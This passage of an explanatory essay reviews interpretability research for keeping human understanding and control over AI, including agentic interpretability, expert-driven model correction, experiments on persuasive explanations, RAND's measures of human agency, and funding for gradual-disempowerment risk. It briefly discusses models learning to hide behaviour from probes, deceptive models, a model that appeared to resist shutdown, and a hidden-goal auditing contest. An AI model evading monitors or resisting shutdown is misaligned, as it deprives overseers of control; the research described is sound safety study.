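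The support desk would face a similar problem. Suppose it lets five of its 50 human agents go each month as the software takes over. A manager who acts on a warning after one month has to rehire five people, but after ten months nobody is left to take the tickets back. An internal reading would make a difference here if it arrived months before other evidence. At Facebook, the first proposal to cut the value of angry reactions came in July 2019, and the company set it to zero 14 months later. The short lead that activations gave in the experiments described earlier would have mattered little there.

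## Can interpretability help people keep their own understanding and control?

When the support desk lets its staff go, it also loses their knowledge, such as the fact that customers often stop replying because they have given up. The people who remain may be unable to judge whether a warning about the software is right. Interpretability has mostly served specialists who look for faults. Some researchers also want it to help ordinary users understand the AI systems they work with, so that these users can still question and correct the systems.

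### A model that teaches its user

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose agentic interpretability, in which a language model takes the initiative in explaining itself to a user over a conversation of several turns. The model works out what the user knows and uses this to help the user understand it better. They have also presented the idea as a way to make gradual disempowerment less likely, because people who understand what an AI system is doing have less reason to leave every decision to it.

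The model's information about the user may be just that she said she had never heard of gravitational waves, or it could be an organised record of what she understands and what confuses her. Without such information, the model can't fit its explanation to what she needs, and it will probably explain too much or the wrong thing.

Kim and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. Their example comes from chess, where earlier research taught grandmasters some of the concepts that the program AlphaZero discovered. A language model with AlphaZero's skill might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and then set puzzles to match. It could also introduce a new word for a concept that people have no name for.

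At the support desk, the model might detect that a new supervisor knows the refund policy but not how the software treats silence. It could show her two tickets that differ only in how long the customer has been quiet and prompt her to predict which one it would close. Kim and colleagues suggest testing understanding by checking whether a person can predict what the model will do in new cases. But the supervisor could predict every case correctly and still not know why customers go quiet, which she would have to learn from them.

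The proposal gives up completeness. A conversation covers only what the user asks and what the model brings up, so it can miss important behaviour. Models also often can't accurately explain their own behaviour, much as fluent speakers can't always state their language's grammar. Kim and colleagues hope a person and a model can work some of this out by discussing hypothetical cases. They admit the results will be hard to test, because each user's replies change the conversation. Their examples are hypothetical, and they report no experiment.

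For models that may be deceptive, they recommend the methods described earlier, such as probes and tracing computations, which don't depend on the model's cooperation. They also suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers strengthen or weaken parts of a model while asking it to explain what changed. They compare this to brain surgery on a patient who is awake. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see for themselves.

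### Experts who correct the model

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a January 2026 research agenda by Barez, relies less on the model's own account. Barez wants people who know medicine or law, but nothing about neural networks, to be able to question a model and change it.

Suppose a family doctor asks why a medical model advises against surgery. A second network, the investigator, reads the medical model's activations and answers in words. Developers train the investigator on cases where they know the right answer. For instance, they tell a model to reply as Harry Potter, then train the investigator to name that persona from that model's activations. In Barez's example, the investigator reports that the advice depended mainly on the patient's heart condition and age, but also on hair colour.

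The doctor replies that hair colour should not matter. A software agent turns this into a question for the investigator ("Is hair color influencing this decision?") with the required answer "No". The agent then adjusts the medical model's weights to bring the investigator's answer closer to "No". The change is permanent, so it also affects the doctor's later patients.

This step could create a new proxy, because the model might learn to hide its use of hair colour from the investigator, just as training against a probe can teach a model to hide things from the probe. Asking the same investigator whether the correction worked would not reveal this. A better test would be to change only the hair colour in a set of patient records and see whether the advice changes. Barez also plans behavioural tests, including a check for substitutes, such as a model that stops using "age" but starts using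 "date of birth".

The agent also has to find out what each part of the model does. A neuron that activates for a 72-year-old patient might respond to age, medical risk or any number above 50. Barez proposes separating the first two possibilities by testing the neuron on a young patient with many risk factors and an old one with few. If the neuron responds to risk in general, removing it to correct an age bias would also damage sound medical judgement.

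One of the agenda's examples shows why permanent corrections are risky. A patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The agenda presents jet lag as the more reasonable diagnosis and has the system steer the model towards it. But jet lag doesn't cause a cough or breathlessness, and a doctor would want to rule out a blood clot in the lung, which long flights make more likely. The correction would teach the model to overlook a dangerous condition in later patients. Barez acknowledges that permanent changes can compound and proposes scanning for side effects after each one, but the scan would have to include cases like this one.

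The agenda proposes a system that is not yet finished. Its main measure of success is the error detection rate. Researchers would plant known errors in a model's predictions and compare how many of them experts catch when given the system's explanations, only the model's written reasoning, or no explanation. They would also count how often experts wrongly reject correct predictions. By this standard, an explanation that persuades a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis is a failure, even if the doctor is satisfied with it.

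### Do explanations improve decisions?

Experiments with written explanations suggest that this is the right thing to measure, because an explanation can make people follow an AI system more often without improving their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people facts about a person and GPT-4o's prediction about that person, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some participants saw the prediction without an explanation, while others saw it with one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

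The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation, and much of the overall increase seems to have come from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The findings on wrong predictions and response times are less firm than the accuracy result, because Marusich and colleagues planned the accuracy analysis in advance and added the other two afterwards.

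In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose a task that people could not easily check. High-school graduates judged whether a model had correctly answered very hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
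|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures support this only weakly. Showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People judged wrong answers best when they saw arguments on both sides, but the improvement over no explanation was about seven percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

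More worryingly, when people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only about 56% of the answers they accepted were right. Their sense of having understood was therefore a poor guide to whether to trust the answer.

The best result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People answered 48.5% of the questions correctly when they saw only a model's predictions and 72.5% when they also saw explanations written by a language model. The model alone scored 60%. Even with explanations, people got fewer than half of the questions right when the model's prediction was wrong. These figures imply that more than 15 of the 24 points gained came from people agreeing more often with correct predictions. *LLM4Trust*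 (2026) reports a much smaller test, in which explanations raised the accuracy of 20 volunteers by 29% and their confidence by 25%.

Explanations may help most when the reader can check them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. But the facts about a student aren't enough to tell whether the student will pass, and the high-school graduates lacked the training to follow the exam problems closely. Readers also have to make the effort to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that links to sources can reduce reliance on wrong answers, although few people inspect the evidence.

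If that's right, the support-desk supervisor would learn little from a note saying a ticket was closed because the customer was satisfied. A note saying it was closed because the customer had not written for 24 hours would be easy to check and would reveal the rule.

The explanations in all of these experiments were text, mostly written by language models, and none came from reading a model's activations. We don't yet know whether explanations drawn from a model's internals would help people catch more errors. Barez's proposed comparison would answer that question.

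### Measuring who decides

Good explanations don't help people who no longer take part in the decision. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, proposes a way to measure people's role in decisions. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome when they agree, and minimal if it loses that power when any member leaves.

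Suppose three managers set the desk's refund policy by majority vote. Any two of them can settle the matter, so there are three minimal decisive coalitions, all human. AI could reduce the managers' influence in three ways:

- **Disenfranchisement:** The company automates two of the managers out of the process, and the third decides alone.
- **AI enfranchisement:** The company gives votes to two AI agents. Any three of the five voters can now settle the matter, which makes ten minimal coalitions, only one of them all human. If the agents run on the same model and always vote together, the managers can overrule them only by being unanimous.
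- **Agenda control:** The managers keep all the votes, but an AI system picks the three policies they choose from. The voting rules are the same as before, and the managers never learn what the system left out.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In their model, the erosion of agency ends with a single minimal coalition deciding everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so an organisation needs to record whether the members are people.

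In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux adds some everyday indicators, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. He emphasises trends over any single decision to delegate. Like Clarke, he expects dependence on AI to make a loss of control hard to reverse, partly because people might no longer have the skills to take over again. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would estimate how a new model might affect human decision-making.

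Most of these indicators need no access to a model's internals. The last column below is an inference from how the tools work, since nobody seems to have tried this.

| Indicator | How to measure it from outside | What an internal reading could add |
|---|---|---|
| How often people override the AI | Logs of recommendations and final decisions | Which accepted recommendations conflicted with what the model represented |
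| Time people have to decide | Timestamps | Nothing |
| Range of decisions the AI makes | Permissions and job descriptions | Very little |
| Who can settle an outcome | Voting rules and sign-off records | Why AI members tend to vote alike |
| Which options people see | Comparison with a list that staff write on their own | Options the model represented but left out |
| Whether people could take over again | A trial day without the software | Nothing |

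The override rate is easy to record but hard to interpret. Suppose the desk's software recommends closing 1,000 tickets and is wrong about 100. Staff override 80 recommendations, including 70 of the wrong ones. A year later they override only 24 out of 1,000, or 2.4%, including 21 wrong ones. At that rate, staff still catch 70% of the errors if the software has improved and is now wrong about only 30 tickets, but only 21% if it's still wrong about 100.

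The desk could tell these cases apart by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many of them the staff catch. This count would measure how alert the staff are, and a probe could find particular mistakes they missed.

Reading a model's internals could help most with detecting agenda control, because a list of options doesn't show what was left out. If the model's activations represent "have a person call the customer" while it writes a list without that option, an inspector has a reason to ask why. But the model may have dropped the option for a good reason, such as cost. If the model never represented an option, its internals wouldn't reveal the omission, and only a person who thought of the option independently would notice that it was missing.

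### Cooperation, time and power

Agentic interpretability needs a cooperative model, which is a serious weakness if the AI may be deceptive. This weakness matters less in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where each system does what its operator wants. But the operator may not want people to understand. For example, a company could tell its support model to reassure customers whose tickets it has closed, and the model would then cooperate with the company rather than the customer.

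A model could use a detailed picture of the user to persuade as well as to teach. People gave higher ratings to conversations in which they risked ceding their judgement to Claude, so a model trained on users' approval might learn to make them feel that they understand even when they don't. Testing whether users can predict the model's behaviour would guard against this better than asking whether they found the explanation helpful.

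Explanations also take time to read, which puts companies that rely on them at a competitive disadvantage. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, argue that companies design AI products to remove all friction, which encourages people to accept answers without checking them. At two minutes per explanation, staff would need about 283 hours to read one for each of policy B's 8,500 closures, and about 110 hours to read only those for the 3,315 tickets that the probe flagged. A supervisor might learn the software's general rules in an afternoon, but would have to relearn them whenever an update changed them. Companies under competitive pressure could therefore be more likely to keep teaching people how a model behaves than to keep explaining every decision, as long as updates are not too frequent.

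The hardest objection is that people can understand a system well and still have no power over it. The boards in Critch's scenario knew that fewer meetings would weaken their control, and cut the meetings anyway. Workers who understand the software that replaced them don't regain their wages or the influence they had when they were needed. Understanding is more useful to people who still have some authority. A supervisor who knows why tickets close too early can argue for a change, and if the company later wants people to take over again, it will need employees like her.

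Barez's agenda would go beyond explaining the model and let experts change it. This would transfer real control to the support staff who talk to customers if they could direct the corrections. But the company that owns the model would decide whose corrections count, and it could accept only those from managers who earn a bonus for each closure.

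## Does funding for interpretability neglect slow and systemic risks?

Researchers built most of the tools described so far to find something hidden inside one model. The support desk needs other things, such as a way to tell which quiet customers have given up and a record of how competing desks behave. Whether anyone works on these depends on which dangers researchers have in mind and what funders will pay for.

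### What interpretability researchers want to prevent

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a detailed account of how its work could help advanced AI go well. The team now starts from a safety problem and looks for a partial explanation that helps, instead of aiming for a near-complete understanding of models. It made this change because it thinks interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights but bad at giving complete or precise explanations.

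One use of interpretability is to explain misbehaviour. If a model inserts a security hole into important monitoring code, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or just confused. Scheming would justify raising the alarm, but the developers would need strong evidence to persuade others to act. Neel Nanda's team investigated a model that seemed to resist being shut down, and he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it had just been very confused.

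The team also wants to strengthen other safety work, for example by showing what a safety technique taught a model. It hopes to stop extremely harmful acts with monitors that need little compute. A probe uses numbers that the model computes anyway, so it needs much less compute than having a second language model read everything, and developers could investigate only the cases it flags. Finally, developers could intervene during training, for example by removing an unwanted concept from the activations so that the model learns a solution that doesn't rely on it. The team warns that enough training pressure defeats such interventions, and that better training data is often a strong alternative.

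None of these uses involves a market, an institution or a gradual loss of human influence. The gap is clearest in the choice between scheming and confusion. A support model that closes quiet tickets because its manager told it to is neither scheming nor confused, so an investigator who considered only those two explanations would miss the problem. A monitor for extreme acts would also find little, since each of policy B's 3,400 empty closures is a small failure. The team hopes that good evidence will help people respond to "warning shots", but a slow loss of control may not include any dramatic incident.

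The team doesn't present its list as complete and invites readers to argue for other uses. One of its research areas, data-centric interpretability, is already fairly well suited to detecting slow change. It involves looking for patterns in large collections of text, such as records of what AI agents have done. For example, Jiang and colleagues ran several chatbots' replies through open models, analysed the features that became active, and found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious. A company could use the same method to look for a growing readiness to give up on customers.

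Nor is the team unaware of the slow scenario. Nanda is a co-author of the proposal to use agentic interpretability against gradual disempowerment.

### Counting people and money

No public tally seems to divide spending between interpretability and slow or systemic risks, but a few sources give partial information. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates how many people work the way Nanda's team does. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists grants managed by an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Open Philanthropy (2025), a large charitable funder, described the technical research it wanted to support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists priorities, drawing on more than 100 contributors from 13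 countries.

| Source | What it covers | Work on single models | Work on multi-agent, systemic or gradual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety | Staff on pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 full-time equivalents | One paper, on agentic interpretability |
| Frontier Model Forum | 11 grants worth over $5 million in total | Mostly tests for biological or cyber misuse, and no interpretability, judging by titles | Two grants on multi-agent systems |
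| Open Philanthropy | 21 research areas | Areas on whether a model obeys its developers, four of them marked as favourites | One of those four covers systems in which AIs check one another |
| Casper and Mindermann | Research priorities, without budgets | Interpretability, with doubts about its practical value | Multi-agent interaction, effects on society, gradual disempowerment and societal resilience |

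The staff estimate covers only the pragmatic branch of interpretability. The host of Nanda's interview said that "potentially hundreds" of people now work on mechanistic interpretability. If there were 300, the pragmatic branch would make up 10–20% of them. These figures are rough, since *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) says its writers are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry.

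*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts organisations and staff across the whole field. Two of its three largest technical categories are interpretability and a miscellaneous group that mixes many kinds of research. One commenter thought the analysis had left out dozens of organisations that do some safety work. Even a complete count would not show how many interpretability researchers have slow scenarios in mind.

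The paper on agentic interpretability would count as interpretability research if papers were sorted by method, and as research on gradual disempowerment if they were sorted by the danger they address. Someone could therefore make gradual disempowerment look more or less neglected by choosing whether to include the paper in that group.

The AI Safety Fund paid for two multi-agent projects and no interpretability, the opposite of what we would expect if funders neglected systemic risks. One project concerns the oversight of large networks of agents. The other, at the University of Toronto, studies how punishing rule-breakers regulates groups of language models, much like the penalties that reduced collusion in the simulated markets described earlier. If all 11 of the fund's grants were the same size, these two would total a little over $900,000. But the fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity,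 cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, so the lack of interpretability grants is little evidence about funders in general.

Open Philanthropy's conditions are more informative than the number of research areas it covered. In its area on jailbreaks and unintended misbehaviour, it mainly wanted studies of models that competently do things their developers had tried to forbid. A support model that follows the company's instructions does not do this. In another area, the research had to improve a single model's worst behaviour without relying on monitors around it. These conditions suit the dangers Open Philanthropy had in mind, but they would exclude a study of how competition between support desks rewards closing tickets without solving the customer's problem.

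The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another charitable funder, recommended roughly $34 million in grants in 2025, mostly for organisations that work on AI. Sorting these grants by broad cause can't show how much of the money supports research on markets or institutions.

Casper and Mindermann give slow risks more recognition, but little detail. In one short paragraph, they accept that control could be lost through gradual disempowerment and see value in research on how that would happen. The entry on loss of control in their summary for policymakers recommends better tests, clear red lines and checks on AI systems that supervise other AI systems, but doesn't mention gradual disempowerment. They also leave policy research out of scope, although many remedies for a slow loss of control are policies.

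### The case that slow risks are neglected

If Critch is right that competition can produce the same bad outcome regardless of which system does which job, research on single models can't address the cause, however well funded it is. Casper and Mindermann make the weaker claim that research on AI's effects on society is "greatly under-emphasized". They attribute this to the difficulty of the work, which requires looking ahead and studying whole systems.

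They also describe a case where such research gave an early warning. Dai and colleagues analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found a sharp rise in discussion of attachment and emotional dependence nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. The method required no access to a model. However, the warning was early only compared with the press, since people were already becoming dependent when they wrote the posts.

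Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) questions whether interpretability deserves its popularity even for the dangers it targets. Nanda had listed 20 ways the field might reduce risk, and Segerie disagreed with most of them. He saw detecting deceptive models as the field's main purpose, but thought this was far beyond the available tools. He also thought some other method would usually work better. For example, he wrote that if DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would most likely have used ordinary prompts.

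Segerie also objected to the hope of listing all of a model's features and checking each one for danger. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. The danger depends on what the whole system does with that ability. Similarly, a chemist can't tell whether a substance is poisonous just from knowing which atoms it contains.

His point about outside information applies to slow risks. A model might follow the rule "consult a recipe book and do what it says", in which case nobody can explain its cooking from the network alone. Suppose the support model looks up the closing policy in the company's handbook, and a manager changes the waiting period from seven days to one. The model will close many more unsolved tickets although none of its weights have changed, so an inspector would need to read the handbook to find out why.

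Segerie's critique is weaker evidence that slow risks in particular need more funding. He wanted more work on governance and coordination mainly because he worried about misuse, accidents and companies building dangerous AI too soon. He has also become more optimistic about interpretability since 2023, partly because of sparse autoencoders, though he still defends his view of the field's priorities.

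Later results also count against his claim that other methods are nearly always better. In the interview, Nanda described a contest in which Anthropic researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked several teams to find it. Most teams succeeded, and the fastest was one of the teams with a sparse autoencoder. But finding a goal hidden in one model doesn't show that the same tools would find a harm that comes from the handbook or from competition between companies.

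### Why a small share may be reasonable

Someone who has spent five years studying activations probably has more to offer on probes than on labour markets, which is a good reason for Nanda's team to choose the problems it did. It is a weaker defence of funders' choices, because funders can hire economists and sociologists without asking any interpretability researcher to retrain.

An interpretability tool built for one danger may also help with another. For example, a direction in a model's activations that tracks sycophancy could help catch a deceptive model or reveal that a chatbot flatters people a little more with each release. Nanda argues more broadly that understanding a dangerous thing probably makes people safer. He no longer thinks interpretability could prove a model safe, but he expects it to be a moderately important part of a collection of safety methods. If he is right, some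 of the money for interpretability already helps against slow risks, whatever the researchers intended.

Interpretability tools don't automatically transfer to new settings. Rose and colleagues found this when they tried their collusion probes on agents that nobody had told to collude. Someone would have to pay for the examples and tests that the slow scenarios need, and a funder who assumes the existing tools will work there has no reason to pay for them.

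The strongest reason to doubt that slow risks are neglected is that counts of AI safety researchers leave out most of the people who study these risks. A count of organisations that focus on AI safety would include few of the economists who study pricing algorithms or the researchers who test social media feeds. Suppose such a count finds 100 people working on interpretability and 10 on systemic risk. If another 150 researchers elsewhere study pricing software, shared models and news feeds, systemic risk is the larger field, with 160 people. Governments also fund some of this work. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has run a grant programme on systemic AI safety.

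But these researchers mostly study one effect at a time. An economist who measures margins at petrol stations isn't trying to find out whether citizens will keep their influence over the state. Kulveit and colleagues raised that larger question, which falls between economics, political science and AI research. Work on the separate effects may be well funded while work on their combined effect is not, and even a generous count of funding in neighbouring fields would not reveal this.

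### Data that would settle it

Funders could publish the amount of each grant and label the grant by method and by the danger it addresses. A project on agentic interpretability would then count as interpretability and as work on gradual disempowerment. The figures would need to include research councils and the staff of AI companies, since a list of charitable grants misses both.

Looking at rejected proposals would show whether research on systemic risk is short of money or of researchers. The AI Safety Fund funded 11 of the more than 100 proposals it received. If this and other funders rejected many good proposals on systemic risk, more money would help immediately. If they received hardly any, they would first have to train or attract researchers.

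Whether the next grant should go to systemic risk depends on what each kind of research finds for the same money, however uneven the current split is. Researchers could test this by adapting the hidden-goal contest. They could build simulated support desks that close unsolved tickets for different reasons, including a trained habit, a manager's instruction and a conflict with customers' assistants. Some teams would get the models' weights, and others would get the instructions, the message records and a budget for phoning customers. All teams would have the same time to find the cause and propose a repair, and the organisers would run each repair to see whether more customers got help. If teams with the weights did better only when the cause was a trained habit, that would be a good argument for spending more on the other methods.

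Some disagreement would remain, because the right share of funding also depends on how likely a slow loss of control is. Someone as worried about it as Critch would want to spend far more on preventing it than someone as hopeful as Shulman.
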